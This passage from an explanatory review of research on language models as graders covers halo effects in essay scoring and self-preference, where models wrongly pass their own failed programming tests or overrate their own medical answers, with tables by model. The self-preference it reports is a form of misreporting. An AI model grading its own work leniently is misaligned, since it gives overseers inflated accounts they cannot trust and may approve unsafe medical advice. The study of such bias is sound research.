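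| Set 7 | .19 | .07 to .36 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .27 to .58 | .53 and .59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli concludes there is no credible evidence of excess halo in models, but leaves open whether they show less than people do.

That caution is justified, because the halo statistic for the same human raters was between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli analyzed them without the models. One possible reason for the difference is that eleven models outnumber two people, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflects the models' scores. If a person thinks an essay is better than those scores suggest, all that person's scores for it will exceed the prediction. The statistic will count this as halo even if the person judged each quality separately.

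Scoring each quality in a separate request reduced halo much more clearly. On 125 Portuguese essays, median halo across six low-cost models fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six improved. The request for a grammar score doesn't include the organization score, though the model's overall impression of the essay may still affect both. The method needs five requests per essay instead of one.

Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. Borman had reduced halo in human raters' scores without making the scores more accurate, and Sunkavalli's test of separate requests measured only halo, in grades for students' essays. Splitting up the work may also have a drawback in self-grading, since Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when models checked one criterion at a time than when they checked the whole list at once. They suggest that a narrow question makes it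 easier for a model to explain away its own failure.

### Splitting a grade into yes-or-no criteria

A rubric of yes-or-no criteria leaves less to the grader's judgment than a described scale, because the grader decides only whether an answer meets each requirement, not whether it deserves a 7 or an 8. Pombal and colleagues tested whether such rubrics also remove self-preference. They had twelve models from five families answer the same prompts and grade their own and one another's outputs.

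The prompts covered three tasks. The first had 541 requests with simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, and the second had 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. Programs could check the criteria for both tasks exactly. The third task had 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by people. For this task, the researchers took the majority verdict of five models, one from each family, as correct.

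Yes-or-no criteria did not remove self-preference, even when they were completely objective. On the programming tests, eight of the twelve models wrongly passed their own failures reliably more often than those of unrelated models. The pattern was weaker on the simple instructions, where eleven of the twelve models wrongly passed their own failures more often, but the difference was reliable for only two. On that task, self-preference was about as strong with yes-or-no criteria as with a single overall score.

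The ratios for programming need some care, because they divide one error rate by another.

| Grader | Its own failed tests that it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests that it passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

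GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it graded other models' code very accurately. It also failed only 337 tests, so wrongly passing 128 of them raises its own pass rate by about 2 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick has a much smaller ratio, but it failed far more tests and wrongly graded most of those failures as passes, which adds nearly 30 points to its pass rate. Judging how inflated a self-grade is therefore requires the error rates as well as the ratio.

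A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, using only tests that both models in each pair had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failures as the other model's. The check is imperfect because the two programs may have failed for different reasons, but the remaining difference is large. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass the failures of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, as those of unrelated models, so using another model from the same developer would not have solved the problem.

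Longer reasoning didn't help either. With the simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.56 and 1.63. These differences could easily be due to chance.

### Which medical criteria are most affected

For the medical conversations, the researchers also calculated the effect on overall scores. They took the gap between a grader's score and the majority's, then subtracted the grader's average gap across all twelve models' outputs to remove its general leniency. GPT-5 overrated its own outputs by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. Five of the twelve models slightly underrated theirs.

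Several of the weaker graders also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so some of the 10.9 points by which it overrated itself are probably ordinary leniency toward weak answers. Most graders underrated GPT-5, so its 4.6-point bonus to itself stands out more. But GPT-5 also had the best medical answers by the majority's verdicts, and if it recognized merits that the five voting models missed, some of that bonus would be deserved.

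Pombal and colleagues analyzed 211,872 verdicts from 400 of the conversations to find out which criteria are prone to self-preference. The odds of an undeserved favorable verdict rose when a grader judged its own output. The table shows how much larger this increase was on certain criteria than on criteria with no topic label or, in the last row, on criteria that reward a merit.

| Type of criterion | Effect of own authorship multiplied by | 95% interval |
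|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Faults that lose points | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The effect for communication could be anywhere from slight to enormous. The result for emergency referrals is more worrying, because a model that wrongly approves its own advice about when to seek urgent care could do serious harm. Models also graded their own work slightly more leniently when a criterion described a fault, such as being too wordy. The length of a criterion made no clear difference. Rewording criteria that describe faults so that they describe merits would therefore probably reduce leniency less than having another grader check the sensitive topics.

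### What a group of graders adds

A majority vote of five models reduced the ratio on programming for four of them. For the simple instructions, none of the changes was reliable, although accuracy stayed the same or improved.

The ratio of 4.18 that remained for GPT-5's programs may not be mainly due to self-preference. Under the same vote, the ratios were only 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick. The group is unlikely to be biased against those two and toward GPT-5, so the ratios probably differ because the weaker models' failures are easier to see.

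Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit of using groups of graders mainly to including accurate ones. Their analysis of 2,497 possible groups doesn't establish this, because they averaged the members' individual ratios instead of calculating how each group would vote. That average was actually higher in groups with more accurate members, probably because GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are both accurate and strongly biased toward themselves.

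On the simple instructions, dropping the criteria on which graders in the group often disagreed reduced self-preference. But failure may also be hardest to recognize on those criteria, and a rubric without them would no longer test for those failures. If a person graded those criteria instead, they would still count toward the grade.
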